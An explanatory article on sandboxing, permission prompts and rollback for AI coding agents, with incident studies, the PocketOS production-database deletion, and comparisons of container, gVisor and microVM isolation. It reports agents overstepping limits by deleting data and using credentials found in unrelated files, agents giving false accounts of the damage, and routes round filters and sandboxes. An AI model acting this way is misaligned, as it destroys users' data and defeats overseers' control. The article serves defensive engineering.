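# Sandboxed execution and rollback for AI coding agents

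## How coding agents act on a computer, and the damage they have done

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as editing a file or running a command, sees the results, and continues until a software task is done. Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

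Coding agents have run commands that erased home directories and wiped whole drives. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted data from a live database (Fortune, 2025). Sandboxed execution and rollback are the main engineering responses to this kind of damage. A sandbox is an enforced limit on what a program can read, change and contact. Rollback means returning files, a running environment or released software to an earlier state.

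In software operations, production is the live system and data that real users depend on. Staging is a copy of that system where developers test changes before releasing them. A credential is a password, key or token that a program uses to prove to a service that it may act there.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. In Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

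When the user types a request, the harness sends it to the model with a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final reply or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness may check the call against a list of rules or prompt the user about it. It then runs the call, adds the result (the contents of a file, an error message, the output of a test) to the conversation, and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next call. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

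Some tools are built into the harness and do fixed jobs, such as reading or searching files. The harness's own code does this work, so it can refuse access to a particular file. The shell tool instead passes a line of text to the shell, the command interpreter that developers type into. Agents need it to run tests, install packages and use Git, the standard system for recording versions of code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude Code can help with anything the user can do from the command line. Anthropic presents this breadth as a feature, but it also widens the range of damage an agent could do.

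A coding agent's commands normally run with the permissions of the developer who launched it. Each process (a running program) carries the identity of the user who started it and normally passes that identity on to any process it starts. So when a developer launches the harness, the harness launches a shell and the shell launches a Python script, all of them run as the developer. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk and the network for every other program. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel compares the process's identity with the file's permissions. This check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the command. Unless someone adds a further restriction, the agent can also reach files outside the project folder, including the rest of the developer's home directory, where developers often keep cloud tokens and SSH keys (credentials for logging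 in to other machines).

Harness makers have tried to block harmful shell commands with filters that match the text of each command against patterns. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six major harnesses and found that their default rule sets ranged from none in Cursor to about 150 rules in Claude Code. Filtering on text works poorly because different commands can do the same thing. A rule that blocks `rm`, the usual deletion command, doesn't block `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` or the many other ways to delete a file. An agent whose built-in reading tool can't open a file can print the same file with `cat`.

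Coding agents run wrong commands for several reasons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) distinguishes overeager behaviour, where the model pursues the user's goal in ways the user never authorised, from honest mistakes, where it misjudges how much an action will affect. Another cause is prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

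### Why approving every command fails

The obvious safeguard is for the harness to show the user each command and wait for approval before running it. Claude Code did this by default until August 2026. In theory, nothing consequential can then happen without the user's consent.

The person approving a command sees only its text, but its effects often depend on things outside that text. Approving `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, authorises everything in the script. `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust project, also runs the build scripts of the packages the project depends on. Zhong and colleagues describe how a malicious package could use its build script to read the user's SSH key and alter the shell's configuration, while the approval prompt shows only `cargo build`.

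Longer commands are no easier to review. In an example from the same paper, a user asks Codex to replace one word in one file, and the approval prompt shows a one-line script with a conditional test, an error message, the edit and a search to confirm it. The user can also turn off future approval prompts for `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files in place.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in production tools show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives users the least information. Harnesses show more for other decisions, with a preview of changed lines for a file edit and a summary for a plan. Users seem to use the extra information. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is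 loose, because a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design.

Users can also get so many approval prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In March 2026 the company reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them.

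In an experiment that Anthropic published in August, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

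Anthropic released these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers worked in a practice environment where nothing of their own was at risk. Developers with a real database at risk might read more carefully, but survey evidence is only partly reassuring. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant clicking defeats the purpose of working faster.

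Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how they reviewed agents' code and approved their actions. Of the developers who carefully checked all or most of the code, 61% still often approved one or more kinds of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither awareness of danger nor high stakes seemed to make developers more careful. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after adjusting for how much and how long they had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems were less careful than their peers with six of the seven types of action. The data are self-reported and the sample came largely from LinkedIn and a paid-survey platform, so the percentages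 may not hold for developers in general.

Many users switch off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing permission for some shell commands, often for an interpreter such as Python. Permission to run an interpreter is close to permission for anything, since a Python program can do whatever the shell can.

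Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check instead. A second model checks each risky action before it runs and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands planted in the tester study, far more than the people did. In March, Anthropic's earlier version let through 17% of 52 overreaching actions from real sessions, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. A better check lets fewer harmful commands run, but the damage from those that do run depends on what they can access and whether anyone can undo them.

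### What the public reports contain

The most detailed account of that damage comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, the public bug reports attached to software projects, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US government's vulnerability database. The reports cover 13 harnesses. The researchers removed duplicates and any case in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They presented the study at SOSP 2026, a leading operating systems conference, along with YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

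They sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated working attack, and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated impact. To label impact and cause, the researchers first analysed 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. The impact figures below cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each row excludes reports where the answer is unknown.

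| Aspect | Share of reports (Zhong and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Overwrote or otherwise wrote to files 44%; deleted 39%; leaked secrets 17% |
| Harm outside the project | 42% (system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| Agent's output afterwards | Continued as if nothing had gone wrong 68%; acknowledged the harm 21%; gave a false account 11% |
| When the user noticed | At once 83%; later 10%; never 8% |
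| Recovery | Easy 31%; substantial effort 29%; partial loss 17%; total loss 23% |

Overwriting is more common than deletion. Typically, an agent replaces source files with placeholder stubs or cuts them to zero bytes, and this damage can go unnoticed for longer than a missing folder. A tool that protects only the project directory would not help in the 42% of cases where the damage was outside it. Some or all of the data was permanently lost in 40% of the cases with known recoverability (the total of the last row). Revoking a leaked credential does not fully undo the leak, because an attacker may already have used it to read private data.

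The causes overlap, with the model's own errors contributing to 168 of the 290 reports, failures of the harness to 218, and problems with user review to 105; in 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically. Some of the errors were tiny. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` but erased the user's home directory, because the shell reads an unescaped `~` as an abbreviation for that directory. Written instructions were weak protection. In 38 reports the model did not follow an instruction that was in its context, and in 28 the harness had dropped the instruction while condensing a long conversation. Only 21 reports involved prompt injection, so most of this harm happened without an attacker.

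Other collections of incidents have similar findings, though they define incidents differently. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) screened 16,586 GitHub issues and confirmed 547 safety failures that arose in ordinary use. They rated 326 of them high or critical, and 170 involved data loss. They also counted harm that didn't involve files. In one case, an agent set up an oversized cloud database without checking prices, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes in detail. No reporter described noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes the person noticed only after the damage. In 17 episodes, the control worked as built but the user could not see what it covered. An enforced control that the user had understood correctly failed outright in only 3.

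None of these collections shows how often agents cause harm per task, because nobody who gathers public reports knows the total number of tasks. The reports are also an incomplete and skewed sample of the harm. A developer who undoes a bad edit with one Git command has little reason to report it, so the 40% share of unrecoverable cases probably overstates the share among all agent mistakes. Silent leaks are probably undercounted, because victims who never notice them cannot report them.

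*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about its own catalogue of 487 records. Among the records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved realised harm, but the share rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded. The reports still show which kinds of damage happen and how, which is enough to judge whether a given safeguard would have blocked them.

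### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its database was deleted on Friday 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which calls 23 April the day before the incident. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) shows the post dated 25 April.

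The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but its remedy was to delete a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The deletion required a token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also be used to destroy data.

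The agent used the token to send a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the company instructions. The request was to delete the volume, which it specified by its identifier. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. This erased the production database and the backups stored on the same volume. The founder said the whole thing took nine seconds.

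The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had a record of them, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the data, as the founder announced in a message dated 27 April and reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

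Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with the founder about the request and the found token but disagrees on two points. The founder wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited in scope. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced one with too much power. He also writes that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard.

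The "confession" in the founder's title is text the model produced when asked for an explanation. It lists the rules the agent had broken and describes a guess that the deletion would affect only staging. Because the model generated this text after the event, it cannot serve as a record of what caused the deletion. The pattern it describes was already familiar. A month earlier, Anthropic had published examples from its internal incident log, including one in which an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

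The damage could have been limited at three points in the sequence, by restricting what the agent could reach, controlling where it tried out its changes, and making sure someone could undo them.

The request would have failed if the agent's commands had been unable to read the file that held the token, if the network had blocked connections to Railway's API, or if the token had covered only web domains. The kernel, the network or the hosting company's server can enforce such limits regardless of what text the model generates, whereas the instructions in Cursor's prompt could not.

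The agent was working in staging, where testing was supposed to be safe, but it had access to a credential that also worked on production. An isolated test environment is a working copy of the application with its own data and credentials and no means of changing production. The same mistaken request there would have destroyed only a copy.

A person who deleted the volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour delay, and has delayed the deletion of backups as well. If the API had had this delay on 24 April, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion that afternoon. Instead, the data was missing until the following Monday.

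## Restricting which files and network addresses a command can reach

A sandbox on a developer's own machine runs a command as the developer, but with only part of the developer's access. The operating system applies the limits to the running process, so they hold however the command is worded, which a filter that matches text can't guarantee.

### A malicious package, step by step

Suppose a developer on Linux asks Claude Code to add a charting library, and the agent picks a package with a malicious install script. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, can run install scripts automatically. This script tries to read the developer's SSH key, send it to an attacker's server, and add a line to the shell's startup file so that the script runs again whenever the developer opens a terminal.

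Suppose also that the developer has prepared for this by switching on the sandbox and barring commands from reading `~/.ssh`, the folder that holds the keys. They have put npm's package registry on the allowlist, the list of network addresses that a sandbox lets programs contact, and have set the sandbox to refuse every other address without asking. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and, once on, still lets commands read key files unless the user forbids it.

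When the agent calls `npm install`, the harness first builds the restrictions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code combines the paths and domains from its sandbox settings and permission rules into one configuration. Here, the command may write to the project folder and a temporary folder, read everything except the forbidden folder, and contact the registry.

The harness then starts Bubblewrap, a Linux tool that gives a process its own view of the filesystem. The process can write to the project folder, can only read most of the rest of the disk, and can't access the keys. It also gets its own network namespace, a private set of network connections, which here has no link to the outside. npm starts only after these restrictions are in place.

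npm still has to download the package, so Claude Code runs a proxy outside the sandbox and gives the command its address. A proxy is a program that relays connections for other programs. npm asks it for the registry, and the proxy finds that name on the allowlist and makes the connection.

Next, npm launches the install script. A child process inherits its parent's restrictions, just as it inherits the developer's identity. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the same inheritance in Codex for Git, package managers and test runners. The script therefore can't open the key or change the startup file, which is on the read-only part of the disk. It has no direct route to the attacker's server, and the proxy refuses to relay a connection to a name that isn't on the list. Claude Code includes the refused address in the command's result, so the model can see what the sandbox blocked.

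macOS has its own mechanism, Seatbelt. The harness writes a profile, a set of rules about which files and connections a program may use, and launches the command under it. macOS then checks the command's actions against the profile. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt on Macs, and according to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the profile covers every process that the command starts.

Landlock, an alternative to Bubblewrap, is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process give up some of its access to files. Cursor uses Landlock and falls back on Bubblewrap. Codex used Landlock when Zhong and colleagues compared the major harnesses, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now lists Bubblewrap with seccomp, a filter on the kinds of request a process can make to the kernel.

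The harness must set file access before the command starts. Zhong and colleagues point out that Bubblewrap fixes the command's view of the filesystem at launch, and that a process under Landlock can add restrictions but never remove them. Neither can pause a command at an unexpected file to let the user decide. If a command needs another folder, the harness must rerun it under looser rules. Network access is more flexible because the proxy is a separate program. When a command contacts an unlisted address, Claude Code can hold the connection open while the user decides whether to allow it.

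### Why file limits and network limits need each other

A sandbox that restricts file access but not network access does little to protect secrets. Most commands need to read files across the disk, including compilers, libraries and configuration, and it is hard to list every secret in advance. If an install script can read one key and connect to the network, it can send the key out without changing any files.

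If only the network is restricted, the script can't send the key right away, but it can alter a file that an unrestricted program will load later, such as the shell's startup file or the harness's own settings. When that program next starts, it runs the attacker's code outside the sandbox, with network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* makes both arguments, and the company's sandbox restricts both file and network access by default.

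The second argument also explains why harnesses protect a few files inside the otherwise writable project folder. Claude Code blocks changes to its own settings, shell startup files and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically on events such as a commit. The only way to lift this protection is to turn off file limits altogether. Anthropic doesn't let a project's own settings do that, so that a downloaded project can't disable the limits meant to contain it. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* lists similar protected paths.

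In the PocketOS deletion, Cursor found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send a deletion request to the hosting company Railway. Under Cursor's current default, a sandboxed command can read files outside the project, so it could still find such a token. But it could not send the request, because Railway is not among the addresses Cursor allows by default. The agent would have to get approval to run the command outside the sandbox.

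A command can also use a credential without holding it. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a meaningless placeholder in place of a token, and its proxy inserts the real value only into requests to hosts that the user has named. GitHub's Copilot does this by default for its users' Git and GitHub logins. Masking prevents a malicious script from stealing the token, but it doesn't prevent misuse. If an agent sends a destructive request to an approved host, the proxy will attach the real token to that request as well. The service that issued the token still determines what it permits.

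### What the main tools allow by default

Of the five main tools, only Codex and Cursor sandbox commands by default. Cursor has recommended this setup since May 2026. GitHub (2026) released local sandboxing for Copilot as a public preview in June, and GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* explains how to enable it. Gemini CLI users turn on a sandbox with a command flag, an environment variable or a setting. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* also describes a separate sandbox for individual tools and how to disable it, but doesn't state whether it is on by default.

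The table gives the limits that apply to a shell command once the sandbox is on and the user has changed nothing else.

| Tool | On by default | Can write to | Can read | Can contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | No | Project and temporary folders | Almost the whole computer | Nothing until the user or the automated check approves an address |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Yes | Project and temporary folders, except `.git` | No default limit listed; users can deny paths | Nothing |
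| Cursor (Cursor) | Yes, for commands that can work within the limits | Project and temporary folders | Files across the computer, including `~/.ssh` | A built-in list of nearly 100 addresses |
| Gemini CLI, on macOS (Google) | No | Project folder | Files across the computer | Anything |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | No | Project and temporary folders, Git data, some build caches | The project, and selected system and developer-tool locations | Any internet address, but not the local network |

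All five restrict writes to roughly the same places, so each would stop the install script from changing the shell's startup file. They differ in whether they would prevent the theft of the key.

With Copilot's defaults, the script can't read the key but can contact the attacker's server. It could still send the project's source code, or one of the package registry tokens that GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* lists among the files a sandboxed command can read by default. With Claude Code and Cursor, the script can read the key, but Cursor's sandbox refuses the connection to the attacker's server, and Claude Code's blocks it until someone approves it. With Gemini CLI's default profile for macOS, the script could both read the key and send it.

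Codex has the strictest default. It blocks network access, so the agent must ask permission before it can install the package with npm. Developers can avoid these requests by turning on network access in the settings, but this opens all outside addresses unless they also turn on a separate proxy feature, which is off by default.

Developers can tighten most of these defaults. Since 1 October 2026, Cursor has offered a mode that limits sandboxed commands to the project and the system files that common tools need. Claude Code has a comparable setting, and Copilot users can restrict network access to chosen hosts.

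The tools also differ in what they do when the sandbox can't start, for example because Bubblewrap is missing. Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has set it to exit instead, and it has no sandbox on Windows outside the Linux subsystem. The Copilot app refuses to run the command, which is safer. Developers therefore can't assume that a sandbox they have switched on is working. Anthropic publishes test commands for checking this, and Copilot has a command that prints the restrictions in force.

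### Tools outside the sandbox

The sandbox in Claude Code covers shell commands and the processes they start. The harness's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox and follow the permission rules instead. A sandbox rule that forbids reading `~/.ssh` stops `cat` but not the built-in reading tool. The previous section described the reverse problem, in which a permission rule on the reading tool did not stop `cat`. A developer who wants to protect a file therefore needs both a sandbox rule and a permission rule.

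Claude Code's sandbox also doesn't cover local MCP servers, which are add-on programs that give an agent extra tools, or hooks, which are commands the user has told the harness to run at set moments. Both run with the developer's full access. Copilot CLI runs local MCP servers inside its sandbox by default. But Copilot's built-in tools run outside it and have separate permission checks, according to *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, a guide for users of Microsoft's VS Code editor.

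Because of these gaps, Anthropic does not consider the shell sandbox sufficient for unattended sessions. For those, it recommends putting the entire harness inside a boundary. The boundary can be Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which uses Bubblewrap or Seatbelt, or a container or virtual machine, which the next section covers.

### Running a blocked command again

When a sandbox blocks a command, the harness usually offers to run it again with fewer limits, because many blocked commands are legitimate and refusing them would leave the agent stuck. In Claude Code, the model can request the second attempt, and either the user or the automated check decides whether to allow it, depending on the mode.

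A user's standing permission for a command also covers running it outside the sandbox. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the second attempt runs outside the sandbox without asking the user. Many developers use one or the other, and for them the sandbox may not be a firm limit unless they also turn off second attempts, a setting Claude Code calls strict sandbox mode.

Codex sends these requests to the user or, if the user prefers, to a second model that reviews them. In Cursor's recommended mode, a small model reviews the request first and can read the script a command would run before deciding. Copilot asks the user, who can approve one command or switch off the sandbox for the rest of the session. An approved command runs with the user's real credentials in place of the placeholders.

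Gemini CLI grants narrower permissions. Its prompt lists the extra folders or network access that the command needs, and approval grants only those, for that run. If a developer approved only network access for the malicious package, the script could connect to the network but still could not change the startup file, whereas a full exemption from the sandbox would allow both.

Like all approval prompts, these show the user a command and not its effects, but they appear less often. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure doesn't show how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped, how many the prompts would have caught, or whether users catch more dangerous commands when they see fewer prompts. They might, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer as the prompts mounted up.

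### External sandboxes

A developer can confine an agent more fully by running the whole agent inside a sandbox, but this also puts the agent's login credentials there. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a development container, a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a different arrangement, which Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, developed with the AI research lab Prime Radiant. The agent runs on the developer's machine as usual, but its commands run in a separate Linux system. This sandbox is external to the agent, but both can be on the same laptop.

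In the simplest of the three prototypes, the developer starts a sandbox server and tells it which folder to share. The server runs a small Linux system inside an emulator, a program that imitates a computer's hardware. The developer then starts a coding agent called Pi with its built-in tools turned off and gives it the server's address. Pi passes every command, file read and file write from the model to the server, which carries them out inside the Linux system and sends back the results. The other two prototypes use Apple's containers and a virtual machine, and all three also work with Claude Code and Codex.

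The sandboxes built into the main tools mostly start with the developer's real machine and take access away, whereas an external sandbox starts almost empty and adds only what the developer chooses. Folders such as `~/.ssh` don't need to be blocked because they aren't there. The network is off until the developer turns on a proxy and lists the permitted hosts. The proxy can also add API keys to requests without revealing them to the agent. With Pi's built-in tools turned off, file reads go through the same boundary as commands, so one set of rules covers both.

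Willison decided against running the agent inside the sandbox. He argues that keeping the two apart stops the agent from modifying itself or its surroundings and makes the boundary easier to audit. He was thinking especially of small, cheap models that run on a developer's own computer, which make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic and OpenAI use additional models to check their agents' actions. Developers who use other models may not have that check, but a sandbox works the same way with any model.

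The arrangement has drawbacks. Commands run on Linux even when the developer has a Mac, so projects that depend on Apple's development tools can't be built in the sandbox. The agent program itself keeps the developer's full access, so the protection holds only if all its tools send their work to the sandbox. The software is also still a prototype and has had none of the use that the built-in sandboxes have had.

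### Where sandboxes fall short

The most common complaint about sandboxes is that they break ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues found that the sandbox fit the task poorly in 41 of their 290 reports. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to the graphics processor. The harness then offered to run each failed command without protection, and the repeated prompts pushed users towards disabling the sandbox entirely.

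Anthropic's list of known problems shows how easily this can happen. Docker, the most widely used container tool, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database drivers ignore the proxy, so they can't reach even a database on the allowlist. On Linux, a sandboxed command can't connect directly to a server elsewhere on the same machine. These limits affect a web application whose tests need a local database. The developer can exempt the test script from the sandbox, but the script then runs with full access, and the agent can edit it if it is in the project folder. Anthropic therefore advises requiring approval for each run and reviewing the script each time.

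A working sandbox also leaves the project itself exposed, because the agent has to change files there to do its job. Limits on file and network access can reduce the wider harm that the same study recorded, but they do little about the 58% of its cases that involved no harm outside the project.

A command may also damage the project's Git history, which is normally kept in a folder called `.git` inside the project. Codex makes this folder read-only, so a sandboxed command that wiped the project would leave every saved version intact, but the agent can't save a new version without approval. Copilot leaves the folder writable, which makes routine work smoother but allows a bad command to damage the history as well.

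Malicious code can also stay behind in the project. In the npm example, the sandbox stopped the install script but left the package where npm put it. If the developer later starts the application from an ordinary terminal, any malicious code in the package runs with the developer's full access.

Programs can leak data through allowed sites, since a program that may contact a code-hosting site to download a library can often upload to it too. Anthropic warns about broad entries such as `github.com`, which is on Cursor's built-in list along with `google.com` and the main package registries. Claude Code's proxy checks the name of the site a program requests but by default does not look inside encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from the upload of a stolen file. Anthropic also cautions that checking names alone may not confine a program to the listed sites if it is built to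 evade the check. For stronger protection, it suggests a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. Limits on commands don't affect what the harness sends to the model's provider, which includes the files the agent reads.

Cutting off the live internet entirely closes more of these routes than an allowlist can. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this for some of their work in autumn 2026, after their models took unintended actions. Anthropic announced in October that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI reported in November that its frontier training now runs without it.

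Everyday software development is harder to take offline because projects depend on packages from the internet. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex first runs a setup phase with network access, which installs the packages that the project specifies. It then removes any stored secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user turns on network access. This protects against a later mistake by the agent, but a malicious install script in one of the packages would run during setup, while the network and the secrets are both available.

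## Containers, gVisor and microVMs

The sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex and the other main tools rely on the kernel of the computer they run on, the host, to enforce every limit. A program that exploits a flaw in that kernel may be able to bypass all of those limits. An ordinary container, which is a group of processes with its own view of files and network, has the same weakness because it shares the host's kernel.

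gVisor and microVMs each put a layer between the agent's code and the host kernel. gVisor, which Google created, is a program that imitates a Linux kernel. A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own real kernel. A developer can run the whole agent, instead of only its shell commands, inside a container, gVisor or a microVM.

### How each design opens a file

When an agent runs `cat config.json`, `cat` opens the file by making a system call, a request to the kernel for something a program can't do by itself. According to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), Linux has roughly 340 system calls, which are entry points to tens of millions of lines of kernel code.

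In a container, the call goes to the host kernel. Docker's default filter first checks the type of call and allows this one because nearly every program needs to open files. The kernel then looks for `config.json` in the container's own view of the filesystem, so `cat` can't name a file outside it. But the same kernel code also serves the host and every other container, and an exploitable flaw in it can let the agent's code escape the container.

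The software that sets up the container can also have flaws. One disclosed in January 2024 in runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, let code in a container escape to the host. runc had left open a file descriptor that gave the code access to the host's filesystem.

gVisor catches the call before the host kernel handles it and passes it to the Sentry, an ordinary program that reimplements around 200 of Linux's system calls. The Sentry works out which file `cat` means and whether `cat` may open it. It has no direct access to the host's files, so it asks a helper process, the Gofer, to handle the file. For its own work, the Sentry makes only about 70 kinds of system call to the host. An attacker therefore has to take over the Sentry first, and then find a second flaw that those few calls can reach.

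In a microVM, the call goes to the guest kernel, a Linux kernel that serves only this virtual machine. The guest kernel finds the file on a virtual disk. If the contents aren't already in memory, it requests them from the disk, and only this request leaves the virtual machine. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, reads the data from wherever the host stores it and returns it to the guest kernel. Firecracker, developed by Amazon, is an example of a virtual machine monitor.

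The processor keeps the guest out of the host's memory, so an attacker who controls the guest kernel is still confined to the virtual machine. To escape, the attacker needs a flaw in the virtual machine monitor, the host kernel's support for virtual machines, or the processor's virtualisation features.

### Known flaws

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measures how much of the host kernel five sandbox products use. The tests ran in May 2026 on one server with an AMD Ryzen 5 3600, 64 GiB of memory and Linux 6.8. Each sandbox started Python and loaded two data-analysis libraries 100 times. The table shows three of the five products: Daytona, which used ordinary containers; gVisor; and E2B, which runs Firecracker. The flaws in the table are those published in the two years to 20 May 2026.

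| | Container (Daytona) | gVisor | Firecracker microVM (E2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What answers the agent's system calls | Host kernel | The Sentry | Guest kernel |
| What must contain a flaw for code to get out | Host kernel, or the program that sets up the container | The Sentry, then usually the host kernel | Firecracker, the host's virtualisation support, or the processor |
| Kinds of system call made to the host in the test | 62 | 41 | 13 |
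| Kinds that the product's filter allows | No filter found | 84 | 55 |
| Published flaws in the isolation software | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Flaws that could help code reach the host | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The container column counts only flaws in runc. Over the same two years, the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws. Many concern hardware or features that a container can't use, but any that an ordinary program can exploit is a possible way out of the container. A microVM's guest kernel may have the same flaw, but exploiting it gives the attacker control of only the guest.

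Firecracker had the strictest filter of the five products, yet both of its flaws could help an attacker reach the host. One was in the code that imitates a hardware device, and the other was in a helper program that confines Firecracker. Andronchik and Lokhmakov knew of no complete host takeover using either flaw. Slow updates can also remove part of the benefit of choosing the stronger design. They found that the self-hosted version of E2B had kept the same Firecracker release for 399 days, which left the device flaw unpatched for at least 44 days, while Daytona's containers had every fix.

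These counts also depend on how hard people have looked for flaws. Microsandbox, another microVM product, runs on an engine with no published flaws, but the researchers found no public programme of automated bug-finding for it and declined to rank it. gVisor's record is more reassuring because Google tests it continuously and publishes the results.

### Start-up time, memory and speed

Containers add the least overhead. Docker starts one from an image, a packaged filesystem that holds the program and everything it needs. If the image is already on the computer, starting the container involves little more than starting a process. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that containers usually start faster than virtual machines and use less memory, because they don't need a second kernel. Programs in containers may also run at close to normal speed.

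gVisor slows programs down because the Sentry has to handle each system call. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents deployed in healthcare on the server-management system Kubernetes, estimates a delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection. That is negligible when the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. Reading a file from start to finish was 20% to 40% slower. These are rough figures for one deployment, and other processors and disks would give different ones.

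The paper describes the slower file access as acceptable because its agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. The slowdown may affect coding agents more, since a build or a test suite can open thousands of files. Some build tools may not work at all. *Sandlock* (2026) warns of compatibility problems with tools that depend on the finer details of system calls, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that gVisor rejected some newer system calls.

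*Tracekit Box* (2026) puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, a general range rather than a measurement on a particular machine. A developer who starts one microVM for an hour's work would hardly notice the delay, but it matters more if every command gets a new microVM. *Sandlock* gives the example of a Python command that takes 50 milliseconds. A 200-millisecond start-up would bring the total to 250 milliseconds, five times as long. Platforms can avoid most of this wait by restoring a saved copy of a microVM that has already started.

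Each microVM also needs memory for its own kernel and for whatever the agent runs. On the Ryzen server, E2B and Microsandbox gave each guest about half a gigabyte by default, while Arrakis, another microVM product, gave each about 18 gigabytes. These figures are the most a guest can use, and only part of that is overhead from the microVM design. If every guest used its full allowance, the server's 64 GiB would hold about 130 of the smaller guests or three of the larger ones.

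### When the agent needs Docker itself

Docker argues that a shared kernel was good enough when containers held code that developers had written and reviewed. A coding agent runs code that nobody has reviewed. It often has to manage containers too, and may need to build the project's image or start a database in a container to run the tests. For this it needs the Docker daemon, the background service that creates containers.

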